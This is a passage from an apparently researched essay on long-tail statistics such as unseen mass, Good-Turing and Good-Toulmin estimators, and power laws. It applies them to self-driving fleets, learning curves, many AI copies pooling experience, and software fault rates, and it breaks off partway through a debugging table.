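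Suppose the fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets one situation per mile, so that it reaches a billion encounters in about five years. If a = 2, only one encounter in 46,000 is new at that point, and halving that fraction would take another 15 years. If a = 1.1, the unseen mass is still 17%, and halving it would take almost 10,000 years. The number of encounters per mile changes these times but not the factors in the last column of the table. The exponent a matters far more, so it has to be measured.

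The formulas also give a simple estimate of the exponent a. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, note that the share of observed types that occur exactly once approaches 1/a as the record grows. In a long record, a is about 2 if half the types occur once, and about 1.1 if 91% do.

### Equal types and halving frequencies

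The slow decline in unseen mass depends on how frequency is spread across types. If there are N equally common types, the unseen mass after n encounters is (1 − 1/N)^n, or about e^(−n/N), which falls exponentially. With 100,000 types, it is still 37% after 100,000 encounters, but 0.005% after a million and effectively zero after a billion.

Koopman's car with 100,000 types of dangerous surprise fits this model if we count only surprises as encounters. The chance that its next surprise is of a new type is 99% after a billion miles of testing, 37% after 100 billion, and practically zero after a trillion. The chance barely falls for a very long time, then drops quite suddenly. Under a power law there is no sudden drop, because there are always rarer types that the driver has only just begun to meet.

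The thin-tailed list, in which each type is half as frequent as the one before, lies in between. The driver meets about 20 types in a million encounters and about 30 in a billion. The unseen mass is about 1.44/n, so ten times the experience reduces it to a tenth. After a million encounters it is 0.00014%, about 1/480 of the unseen mass for a power law with a = 2.

Real lists of situations can also change shape among the rarer types. Any real list is finite, so a power law has to stop somewhere. Once a driver has met nearly every type, the unseen mass falls exponentially, at a rate set by the rarest type. If that type comes up once in a trillion encounters, the exponential fall starts too late to help much with planning.

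### When one example is not enough

A learner may need several examples of a type, say m, before it can handle that type. The share of encounters it can't yet handle is the combined frequency of all types it has met fewer than m times. Good and Turing's method also estimates this, as the share of the record made up of types met at most m times. If the test car needs two examples, the estimate rises from 15% to 25%, because the two wrong-way cyclists now count.

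Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, under a power law, the number of types the learner has met at least m times still grows as n^(1/a), but with a smaller constant. The share of encounters it can't handle still falls as n^(−(1−1/a)), but with a larger constant. If the learner needs ten examples of a type instead of one, that share after a million encounters is 0.24% instead of 0.07% at a = 2, and 41% instead of 32% at a = 1.1.

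A learner with about ten times the exposure has met most types about ten times as often. If a learner needs ten examples of each type instead of one, it needs about 12 times the exposure at a = 2, and 16 times at a = 1.1, to reach the same unhandled share. That factor is the same however low the target share is, but a learner that needs a thousand examples of each type needs more than a thousand times the exposure. For a fleet, that means waiting centuries instead of months.

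### Predicting new discoveries

The unseen mass gives only the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type. A company deciding whether another year of driving is worth the cost needs to know how many new types that year will bring.

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find if he went back for another two years. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reproduces Corbet's table, which lists 118 species caught once, 74 caught twice, 44 caught three times, and so on. Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later improved on Fisher's answer.

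Their method starts with a single species that Corbet would expect to catch λ times in two years. If he goes back for t times as long, the chance that he missed it on the first trip and catches it on the second is

e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)).

The bracket expands into tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …, and multiplying by e^(−λ) turns each term into something Corbet had counted. The chance of catching the species exactly once on the first trip is e^(−λ)λ, the chance of catching it exactly twice is e^(−λ)λ²/2, and so on. Adding up over all species, and writing Φ_i for the number of species caught i times, gives

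expected new species = tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For another two years, t = 1, and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75. For one more year, t = 1/2, and the sum is about 45, so Corbet could expect about 45 of the 75 new species in the first year back and only about 30 in the second.

The formula becomes unreliable for longer trips because the powers of t grow without limit. With t = 2, or four more years, Corbet's table gives 8,388 new species. Leaving out the 6 species that he caught 15 times changes the estimate to minus 188,220.

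Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the sum by cutting it off at random points and averaging the results. A single cut-off produces a large error, but the errors from different cut-offs tend to have opposite signs and cancel. They prove that this works for up to roughly log n times as much exposure as the record contains, and that no method that must work for every possible list can do much better. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14 and that of a billion about 21, so increasing n from a million to a billion raises this multiple by only about half.

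Predictions become inaccurate well before that. According to *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), when n draws are used to predict the next rn, the best possible mean squared error is about n^(−2/(r+1)) times the square of the number of further draws. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a driver with a million encounters could predict the number of new types in the next million with a typical error of 0.1% of those encounters. For the next nine million, the error could be 25% of those encounters. These figures are for the least favourable list, and ordinary lists are easier to predict.

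To see further, the forecaster has to assume a shape for the tail. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes a power law and shows that a very simple forecast is then about as accurate as a more sophisticated one. If a driver has met S types and drives r times as much again, the expected number of new types is

S × ((1 + r)^α − 1),

where α, the share of the S types met exactly once, stands in for 1/a. Corbet's table lists only the species he caught up to 15 times, but whatever the number of commoner species, the formula predicts between 82 and 90 new species for another two years. Good and Toulmin's formula, which assumes no particular tail, gives 75. The two are close enough over that span, but for a trip fifty times as long nobody could check one against the other.

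Eriksson also relaxes the assumption that draws are independent. Butterflies that Corbet caught on the same day probably came from the same habitat, so it is more plausible that days are independent than that individual butterflies are. Similarly, a flood can bring closed lanes, stalled cars and dead traffic lights in a single afternoon. The forecasts still work if each draw is a group of types, as long as group size is limited. Without a limit, prediction can be hopeless. In Eriksson's example, all animals live in one cave, so an explorer discovers either none or all of them, and there is no way to tell from earlier observations how many there are.

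### What a record cannot settle

Mossel and Ohannessian prove that, without assumptions about the list, no method can reliably estimate even the unseen mass at the next encounter with a small relative error, meaning an error that is small compared with the unseen mass itself. Relative error is usually what matters. If the true figure is one in a million, an estimate of one in a thousand is wrong by less than 0.1 percentage points but is still a thousand times too high.

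The proof uses a list similar to the halving one, except that each frequency after the first is split between two types, a quarter to one and three quarters to the other. Nobody knows which type is more common. If a driver has met every type before a certain pair, one member of that pair, and none after it, the unseen mass is 40% larger when the missing member is the more common one than when it is the rarer. The same record can come from a list of either kind, so any estimator must give the same answer for both and be wrong for at least one.

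This situation can recur however long the record gets, so for every estimator there is some list on which it never converges. The proof guarantees an error of at least one part in 10,000 with a probability of at least one in 10,000. Those values alone might be too small to matter to an engineer, but Mossel and Ohannessian didn't try to find the largest values they could prove.

Good and Turing's estimator has a more practical problem with the halving list. The number of types that occur exactly once in the record averages 1.44, whether the record has a thousand encounters or a billion, so the estimate is 0, 1/n, 2/n or 3/n, more or less by chance. Under a power law, a million encounters include about 700 such types at a = 2 and 320,000 at a = 1.1, so chance shifts the estimate by only about 4% and 0.2% respectively. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues prove in *On consistent estimation of the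 missing mass* (2018) that the estimator's relative error shrinks as n^(−1/(2a)) under a power law and that no other estimator improves faster.

The unseen mass is easiest to measure when it is large. A record with many types that occur only once is good evidence of a large unseen mass, even without assumptions about the tail, because the estimator's absolute error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for any list. If there are hardly any such types, one can tell that the unseen mass is small but not how small.

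A safety engineer who only needs an upper limit on the unseen mass can get one without assuming a shape for the tail. The engineer fixes the list of known types and then continues driving. If the next n encounters include no new type, the unseen mass is below 3/n with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This method doesn't estimate how much more driving it would take to reduce the unseen mass itself.

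### Hutter's learner

The sum for the unseen mass also gives the error rate of a very simple learner in machine learning. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) wanted to explain why the errors of large neural networks fall as a power of the amount of training data, n, as researchers at Baidu and OpenAI had found. The error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters should fall as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), depending on the error measure, but the measured curves were flatter.

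Hutter's learner stores every example with its correct answer, recalls that answer if the same item comes up again, and fails if the item is new. Its expected error after n examples is Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^n, where p_k is the probability of item k. If these probabilities follow a power law with exponent a, the error falls as n^(−(1−1/a)). If the error falls more slowly than n^(−1/2), a is below 2. In simulations with a = 2 and a = 1.1, the fitted decay exponents came close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.09.

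If the stored answers are sometimes wrong, the part of the error that comes from unseen items still falls with the same exponent as without noise. The learner has to take a majority or an average of the answers, which adds a term to the error for the time it takes to average out the noise. Its error also can't fall below the level of the noise.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to learning in general, including the old finding that the labour needed to build an aircraft falls by the same fraction with each doubling of output. It attributes exponential learning curves to homogeneous environments and power-law curves to environments with a heavy tail of rare situations. The sums above also show that a heavy tail produces a power law. Inferring a heavy tail from a power law is less safe, because Hutter shows that a thin tail such as the halving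 list also produces a power law, 1/n. Only a curve flatter than 1/n points to a heavy tail, and even then other explanations are possible.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but believes it captures at least one true reason for the measured curves. He doesn't know whether the relation between the two exponents holds outside the model.

### If one type teaches nothing about another

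All of these calculations assume that the list of types is fixed, but it changes slightly over time. Cities now have rental scooters and delivery robots that drivers twenty years ago never met. The most important assumption, though, is that meeting one type teaches a learner nothing about any other. This holds for Hutter's learner by construction but fails for any learner that generalises.

How much this matters depends on how the learner generalises. Suppose each lesson also covers the 49 types closest to it in frequency. The list then has a fiftieth as many entries, each about fifty times as common, and the tail exponent stays the same. This has exactly the same effect as fifty times the exposure. At a = 1.1, it would lower the unseen mass after a billion encounters only from 17% to 12%.

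Suppose that the groups get larger as the types get rarer, so that one lesson covers types 2 and 3, another types 4 to 7, another types 8 to 15, and so on. Twenty lessons then cover the million most common types. The group frequencies form a geometric list, each about 7% lower than the one before, and the unseen mass is about 14/n. After a million encounters it is 0.0014% instead of 32%, although the frequencies of the types are unchanged, with a still 1.1.

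No learner groups situations this neatly, and a lesson that seems to cover half a million rare types may be wrong for some of them. Hutter notes that his analysis would nearly apply to a learner that generalises if one could divide all situations into fixed groups in advance. He thinks it more plausible that the right grouping depends on the data and changes as more data arrive, which would also change the exponent.

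*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with one in which a few layers of hidden rules generate every item, much as grammar generates sentences. With too few examples, the learner can't distinguish the correlations that reveal the rules from chance, and its error stays high. Past a certain number of examples, it can infer the rules, and its error drops along an S-shaped curve, which experiments with deep neural networks confirmed. Such a learner can handle combinations it has never met, so the unseen mass no longer measures its error. Counting types of driving situations can't show whether driving is closer to Hutter's model, where each type must be memorised, or to the model with shared rules.

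## What many copies learning in parallel change in the calculation

The slow decline of the unseen mass matters less if a learner can collect observations quickly. A person needs decades to build up a career's worth of experience, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow and pool what they learn.

### The case for copying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He expects "duplicability" to be one of the advantages of digital minds. Brains reproduce slowly, and a baby remembers nothing of what its parents learned, whereas a copied program starts with everything the original had learned. Copies could also share memories by regularly synchronising their databases. Bostrom imagines a billion copies doing this, so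 that each one has whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years gains 80,000 hours of experience. A billion copies would together gain as much as 12,500 such careers in an hour. Even a thousand copies would gain a career's worth every 80 hours, or a little over three days.

Bostrom adds that memories can only move directly between systems that store them in the same format. Identical neural networks meet this condition because they store what they know in their weights, the numbers that set the strength of their connections, and each weight has the same role in every copy. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes how copies can share what they learn. Each copy processes different data and calculates how to change its weights to learn from them. The copies then all apply the average of these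 changes, so they stay identical. If the changes are small, this has about the same effect as one copy learning from all the data.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because their copies can share changes to their connections. People can't copy their connections into another brain, so a student has to learn to imitate the teacher, which is slow. In the interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they share their changes. But that is the amount they send, and very little of it is new if the copies have all seen much the same thing.

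Hinton's procedure is standard in training, but the copies people use at work have mostly not learned from that work in the same way. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel called this lack of learning on the job a huge problem and expected a sudden jump in the value of AI once someone solves it. Copies could then do different jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learn, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought such an AI might soon become a superintelligence, even without better algorithms.

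### Feedback from the real world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that learning can speed up so much. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve at tasks with serious consequences. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, quotes their comparison of self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. For the cars, better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which led to better software. The process took AlphaZero a few hours but took the cars more than two decades, because safety limited how much more driving each round could add.

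Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes the argument more generally. Inventions lead to products, people adopt the products, and organisations then change how they work. Progress at each stage depends on feedback from the later ones, so faster research alone can't speed up the whole process. Narayanan writes in a set of slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI now needs to learn by doing.

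In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan does not think engineers will always have to write code for each unusual case. He thinks AI can learn to handle these cases, but often only by doing tasks inside real organisations. He also thinks the harm errors cause matters as much as the supply of data. A research assistant that writes a poor report usually does less harm than an agent that spends its user's money on the wrong thing.

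Suppose the public tolerates only a fixed number of accidents a year in unfamiliar situations, and a fixed share of encounters with new types ends in an accident. The fleet can then meet only a fixed number of new types a year, however many copies are ready to run. Under a power law, the number of types met grows as n^(1/a), where n is total exposure. Over t years, n can therefore grow only as t^a, and the unseen mass falls as 1/t^(a−1). Waiting ten times as long cuts the unseen mass by 90% at a = 2, but by only about 20% at a = 1.1.

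The calculation fits cars better than copies that write software on an isolated computer, where they can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. It also assumes that a copy has to encounter a type of event in the real world to learn it. AI Futures Project objects that a teenager can learn to drive with a few months of occasional practice, and that some drive passably after 10 to 20 hours. If AI needs so much longer, that is probably because it learns less from each example, and the group sees no reason why this can't improve, perhaps beyond the human level.

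This is a good objection to any fixed limit on learning speed, but the teenager has already spent more than 15 years watching how people and objects move, and can still be a dangerous driver. Passable driving also depends mostly on handling common situations.

Narayanan accepts that good generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count against his view. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who is more worried about rapid progress, thinks companies might build a very flexible system almost entirely through simulated environments and internal use. They disagree mainly about how much a system can learn without wide deployment.

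### What a thousand copies are worth

If nothing restricts deployment, and N copies have independent experiences and share every lesson, together they learn from N times as many encounters as one copy would. The laws for a single learner then give the unseen mass for that larger number of encounters. The table compares one copy after a million encounters with a thousand copies after a million encounters each.

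| Frequencies of types | Unseen mass, one copy | Unseen mass, a thousand copies | Reduction | Copies needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each half as common as the last | 0.00014% | 0.00000014% | 1,000 times | 10 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 0.07% | 0.002% | 32 times | 100 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 10 times | 1,000 |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 32% | 17% | 1.9 times | 100 billion |

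Copying therefore helps least where the tail is heaviest, because each new type the copies find there is too rare to make much difference. This is true even though a thousand copies meet about 530 times as many types as one copy does at a = 1.1, compared with 32 times as many at a = 2.

The fleet as a whole also meets more new types than a single copy would. At a = 2, after every copy has had a million encounters, each one meets new types about 1/32 as often as a lone copy would, which is better for its users. But the thousand copies together meet about 32 times as many new types a day as the lone copy, and at a = 1.1 about 530 times as many, so the company's repair team has far more to do.

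All these figures assume that one example of each type is enough. The research organisation Forethought expects that when AI first matches humans at AI research, it will benefit from more parallel copies but will generalise less well and need more examples. Suppose a person needs one example of each type and a copy needs a thousand. By the formulas for repeated examples, matching one person would then take about 1,300 copies at a = 2, or 1,700 at a = 1.1, if each copy works for as long as the person.

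In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel scorned a related hope that a million copies of an automated researcher would work out how AI could learn efficiently from experience, without having that ability themselves. He compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. Unlike the business, a slow learner does benefit from volume, because each example still teaches it something. But if a learner needs a thousand examples of an event that has happened only five times, more copies will not supply them.

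The figures also assume that the copies have independent experiences and that every lesson reaches all of them immediately. When either assumption fails, adding copies often doesn't help, but spreading them more widely or repairing faults faster sometimes does.

### Copies with the same experiences

Suppose a company wants to know how well its delivery robots perform on an average day, so it scores 1,000 of them in one city on one day. If it rains that day, they all do worse. Each robot's score has a part that all the robots share, due to the weather, and a part of its own. Averaging the scores cancels most of the individual differences but leaves the shared part unchanged.

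If c is the correlation between any two scores, and σ² is the variance of a single score, the average of N scores has a variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)c)/N. With M independent scores it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent robots that would tell the company as much:

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)c).

At c = 0.01, the weather accounts for only 1% of the variance in the scores. Yet 100 robots are equivalent to only about 50 independent ones, 1,000 to 91, and a million to just under 100. M approaches 1/c as N grows, so at this correlation no number of robots is equivalent to more than 100 independent ones.

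The company would learn more by testing fewer robots for longer. If each day's weather is independent of the last, 100 robots tested over ten days give about as much information as 500 independent scores. Testing 1,000 robots on a single day takes the same number of robot-days but gives only as much information as 91 independent scores. Testing in several cities with different weather would help in the same way.

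The formula applies to averages, such as a failure rate, and is only an analogy for coverage. A million robots may still discover more types of situation than 100 can, because on the same rainy day one may meet a loose dog and another a film crew. Coverage depends on how often the copies meet the same rare types, which a correlation between their scores doesn't measure. A million copies watching the same stock market would see mostly the same events, while a million doing different jobs might see very different ones, even if a slow internet connection made all their scores fall together.

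Identical copies can also end up with similar experiences, because they tend to make the same choices in the same circumstances. If they all take the same route through a city, they learn little about the other streets. A company can reduce this overlap by giving the copies different tasks, places or instructions.

### Events that strike every copy at once

A severe solar storm or a worldwide financial crisis can affect all copies of a system together. Such an event is a common shock. If one occurs every 30 years on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is

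1 − e^(−10/30) = 28%.

If an event happens on average once every 30 years and all copies would see it at the same time, a company would have to wait 90 years for a 95% chance of seeing one, whether it runs one copy or a billion. When one does happen, a billion copies may record it in great detail, but they still have only one example of how such events unfold.

Common shocks, which reach every copy at once, also limit coverage. Suppose a randomly chosen tenth of all situation types are shared in this way, and the copies meet the rest independently. A thousand copies learn the shared types no sooner than one copy would. If each type is half as common as the last, a thousand copies reduce the unseen mass by a factor of only about 10, instead of the 1,000 they would achieve if they met every type independently. The factor is 8 instead of 32 at a = 2, and 1.7 instead of 1.9 at a = 1.1. The loss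 is greatest for the thin tail, where copying otherwise works best. Even an unlimited number of copies could not reduce the unseen mass more than tenfold.

Some events that seem to be common shocks are only regional. A great flood may strike every copy in a city and none in the next country. If a company has copies in 20 regions, and each region independently has such a flood once in 30 years, the company has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one in ten years. A few copies in each region are enough, while a million in one region would have only a 28% chance. If an event affects the whole world, spreading the copies doesn't help, and the company has to rely on historical records or simulation.

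### The same fault in every copy

Because copies have the same weights, they also have the same faults. Suppose one such fault causes a failure once per million hours of operation on average. A single copy would run for about 114 years before its first failure. A million copies that run day and night have a failure about once an hour, so the company can learn of the fault almost immediately. But if the repair takes two weeks, or 336 hours, the fleet continues to fail in the meantime. The expected number of further failures is

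N × rate × delay = 1,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × 336 = 336.

The repeated failures may help engineers diagnose the problem, but the copies don't benefit until they get the repair.

A fleet of 1,000 copies would run for about six weeks before its first failure, and on average only 0.34 more failures would follow before the repair. The total would be about 1.3 failures, compared with 337 for the million copies. The risk to each copy's user is still lower in the larger fleet, at 337 in a million compared with 1.3 in a thousand. Adding copies raises the total number of failures but can lower each user's risk, though never below the failure rate multiplied by the repair delay, about one in 3,000 here.

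Faster repairs reduce the number of further failures. If engineers fix the fault in a day, the million copies have 24 more failures, instead of the 336 they would have in two weeks. If the company can switch off the affected function within an hour, they have about one. The company can also release new software to a small part of the fleet first, which reveals common faults before they reach most copies. But 1,000 copies running for two weeks have only a 29% chance of revealing this fault, so it would probably still reach the other 999,000.

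Another precaution is to use two different systems, each on half of the machines. A fault in only one of them would cause 168 failures during the two weeks. As with the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed, the benefit depends on how independent the two systems' faults are. Using two systems also gives up some of the easy sharing that made copying attractive, because different networks can't simply average their weight changes. They can share recordings of what happened, but each has to learn from them separately.

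### Turning a failure into a lesson

The count of failures before a fix begins with the first one somebody notices, so it leaves out any earlier ones. If people report only one failure in a thousand, the fleet in the example will have about 1,000 failures before the first report, then 336 more during the repair. Adding copies makes the first report come sooner but doesn't reduce the number of failures before it.

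The copies can't always report their own failures, since a copy that doesn't understand a situation may not realise it has handled it badly. Asking another copy to check may not help if both have the same blind spot. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay that AI was worse than people at reliably judging its own work and at learning from few examples. He considered these differences of degree and said AI was improving at both.

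Human checking becomes expensive at this scale. A million copies produce a million hours of records every hour. If software picks out 0.1% of those hours for review, the company needs 1,000 people watching at normal speed at any moment.

Someone then has to turn the records into training. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, warns that collecting records of an AI agent's work is not enough, and that long tasks that use many software tools are especially difficult to learn from. Feizi (2026), in *Continual Learning for AI Agents*, says that a lasting repair must address the cause of the failure, and that engineers need an environment in which they can replay the failure and evidence that the agent can still do what it could do before. Feizi founded a company in this field, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the requirements are sensible.

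The last of them matters because new learning can overwrite old. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that the human hippocampus stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, and that language models have no equivalent. Developers usually adjust a model's weights in large batches before release, and praising the model in a chat doesn't change them.

Suppose a repair teaches the copies to handle a type that makes up one encounter in a million, but has a 1% chance of ruining a skill they need in one encounter in a thousand. The expected loss is one encounter in 100,000, ten times the gain. Testing can prevent most of this damage because the skill is common and easy to check. Damage to another rare skill is harder to detect. The danger grows as a fleet moves on to rarer types, because each repair brings a smaller benefit while the possible damage stays just as large.

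Averaging the copies' changes also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand has encountered a flooded street, its experience contributes only a thousandth of the average change. Engineers can compensate by saving the example and repeating it in training, but only if someone has recognised its importance.

Copies can also share written notes, which takes almost no time and doesn't change their weights. This works well for a closed road or a changed password, but not for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He had also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo improvements because its summary of earlier work left out the reasons for them. In a comment on the essay, someone who worked on the forecast *AI 2027* described a cruder solution,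 in which companies train the model further on new data, including data from real jobs, every week and eventually every day. For the fault in all million copies, training daily instead of every two weeks would prevent more than 300 failures.

### New types in a changing world

The unseen mass keeps falling with time only if the list of types stays the same. Suppose every type lasts exactly five years before a new one, just as common, replaces it. Experience more than five years old is then useless. For the fleet that meets a billion situations in five years, the unseen mass will average at least about 0.004% at a = 2, or 19% at a = 1.1, however long the fleet drives.

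More copies lower this floor because they learn each new type sooner. A fleet a thousand times larger lowers it by the usual factors of 32 and 1.9. But if a type lasts one week and the training cycle takes two, the retrained model is always ready too late. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* gives the example of robots in physical surroundings that change too fast for occasional retraining. A company can shorten the cycle or build a system that copes with unfamiliar situations without retraining.

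Copies can also cause some of the changes. When people find a trick that fools one copy, they can use it on all the others until the flaw is fixed. Shared lessons can also lose their value in competition. Narayanan asks how a copy of an AI could have an edge in running a company if everyone else can use the same AI. Cotra mentions a similar effect on GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared software. If AI learns to solve one kind of problem there, people will use it for all problems of that kind, and the remaining problems will be the ones it can't solve. Its success rate on those problems may not rise even though the AI has improved.

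Forethought expects a similar difficulty when AI does research. An AI's skill with existing techniques relies heavily on what people have written about them, but there will be no textbooks or blog posts about a technique the AI has just invented. It could still make progress, though more slowly, by generating millions of examples to learn from.

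## How heavy the tail is in measured data

Whether a large fleet or a thousand copies can cover the tail depends mostly on the tail exponent a. At a = 2, a thousand copies cut the unseen mass by a factor of 32, while at a = 1.1 they don't quite halve it. Measuring this exponent requires counting how often each type of situation occurs, including the rare ones. Few such counts exist for driving, but more data exist for software faults and for the tasks people give to AI systems.

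### Rare situations in Waymo's logs

Xu and colleagues released 4,021 segments from Waymo's driving logs, each 20 seconds long, showing situations that they say occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. The frequency calculated from their mileage counts is slightly higher, at 0.032%. They also say the segments total about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to 22 hours. *UniUGP* (2025), which uses the dataset to train and test a driving model, gives the frequency as 0.003%, a tenth of the original figure.

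Even from the right percentage we can infer little about the exponent, because almost any distribution can have a tail that holds 0.03% of encounters. If each type is half as common as the one before, that tail starts at about the 12th type. Under a power law with exponent a = 2, it starts at roughly the 2,000th type, and with a = 1.5, at roughly the six-millionth.

To tell these lists apart, we would need a count for each type. Xu and colleagues sort their segments into only 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and cut-ins, including one called "Others". The proportions in the dataset also reflect what the team looked for. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate the rarity of scenes from several driving datasets between 0 and 100. The rarest tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93, and Waymo's dataset as a whole scored well above the others. These scores are decent evidence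 that the scenes are unusual, but we can't convert a score of 93 into a number of miles between encounters.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios and defines the long tail much more broadly than Waymo does. It includes hand-picked difficult scenes, bad weather, construction zones, and anything outside the most common 80% of driving in nuScenes, an established public dataset. Since 88% of nuScenes scenarios take place by day, driving at night is in the tail, and so are overtaking and changing lanes. A tail that starts at 80% holds about a fifth of all driving, more than 600 times Waymo's share. It would also hold about a fifth of a thin-tailed distribution, so this definition can't show whether a tail is heavy.

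### When is a collection of scenarios complete?

Engineers who test driverless cars against a collection of recorded scenarios want to know whether the collection is missing anything. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) follows a 2019 proposal by Hauer and colleagues to treat this as a coupon collector's problem. In the classic version, each packet of cereal contains one random picture card, and a child wants to know how many packets it takes to get the full set. Here the packets are recorded scenarios and the cards are scenario categories.

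If there are Q equally common categories, the chance that n recordings include all of them is about

(1 − e^(−n/Q))^Q.

If 100 categories are equally common, about 760 recordings give a 95% chance of capturing every category at least once. If their frequencies instead follow a power law with a = 2, meaning that frequency is proportional to 1/rank², reaching the same chance takes more than 80,000 recordings, because the rarest category appears only about once in 16,000.

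This calculation needs a list of categories, so it can't account for categories that nobody has listed. The 2025 paper therefore reverses it, starting with the size of a collection and finding the frequency above which the collection contains every category, at a chosen level of confidence. If that threshold is one in a thousand, at most 1,000 categories can be that common, so about 9,900 independent recordings are enough to include them all with 95% confidence.

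This guarantee is useful, but the categories below the threshold may still matter. Together they make up 2.5% of encounters at a = 2 and 62% at a = 1.1. The collection will include some of them by chance, but the method doesn't estimate how many are missing.

A collection can also look more thorough than it is. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness. One kind of coverage measures how much of the recorded driving the scenarios account for. Completeness requires that the recordings contain everything relevant to the conditions the car must handle, and that the scenarios describe the relevant details. A database could achieve full coverage by labelling every second of a year's recordings as "following", "braking" or "cut-in", yet contain no driving in snow because none fell that year.

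### Koopman's ceiling

The case for a very heavy tail in driving comes mainly from Koopman's argument about fixing failures one by one. In that argument, a billion miles of testing and repairs made the car with 100,000 types of surprise only 1% safer. In the same 2018 talk, Koopman equated a billion miles with about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

The height of the ceiling depends on the frequencies. Suppose a car again starts with one surprise per million miles and its engineers fix every type they meet in a billion miles, but the types' frequencies follow a power law. By the formula for the unseen mass after 1,000 encounters, the distance between surprises rises to 46 million miles at a = 2, 11 million at a = 1.5, and only 1.7 million at a = 1.1. Another nine billion miles would raise it to about 145 million at a = 2, but only to about 2.1 million at a = 1.1. Under a power law,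 repairs keep increasing the distance, but at a = 1.1 the increase is so slow that an engineer could hardly distinguish it from a ceiling.

Koopman chose his numbers to illustrate the problem and had no measured frequencies, but his practical advice doesn't depend much on those numbers. He points out in his slides that test tracks and simulators only test situations somebody has thought of. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and building cars that detect when they are in one. Such a car doesn't need to have met a situation before to stay safe in it, but it has to recognise in time that the situation is unusual.

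### Software faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Software companies are in a better position to measure a tail, because engineers can often trace a failure to a particular fault and count how often that fault causes trouble. Edward Adams did this at IBM in 1984. He assumed that each fault caused problems at random, at its own rate, and estimated how the rates varied. Fenton and Neil (1999) report in *Software metrics* that he found a small proportion of the hidden faults caused most of the failures in use.

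Software faults can differ greatly in how often they cause errors. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand such faults together cause as many errors as a single fault that appears every five years. The supplier still hears about these rare faults if enough customers use the program. With 10,000 customers running it around the clock, each fault causes an error about twice a year.

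Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes before the faults affected them. A customer who runs the program for ten years has a 0.2% chance of meeting a particular 5,000-year fault. Installing the fix takes work and may introduce a new fault. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a relatively small number of frequent faults, which users found early in the program's life. For most faults that came to light after some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to wait and fix only what went wrong. Adams counted problems without weighing their severity, so the advice suits an office computer better than an aircraft.

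In Adams's data, most of the faults were in the tail, but they caused only a minority of the failures. This roughly fits a power law with a fairly high exponent, and it is much less discouraging than Koopman's example. It also means that the number of known faults is a poor guide to reliability. Fenton and a colleague studied two releases of a large commercial system and found that almost all the faults testers caught before release were in parts of the program that gave almost no trouble afterwards. Fenton and Neil suspect that testers had examined those parts more thoroughly, but they had no figures on testing effort.

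Littlewood and Strigini also give a debugging record from which we can estimate an exponent. Engineers tested a command and control system and tried to repair the fault behind each failure. The table shows three of the ten rows, in the paper's units of running time.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
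| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

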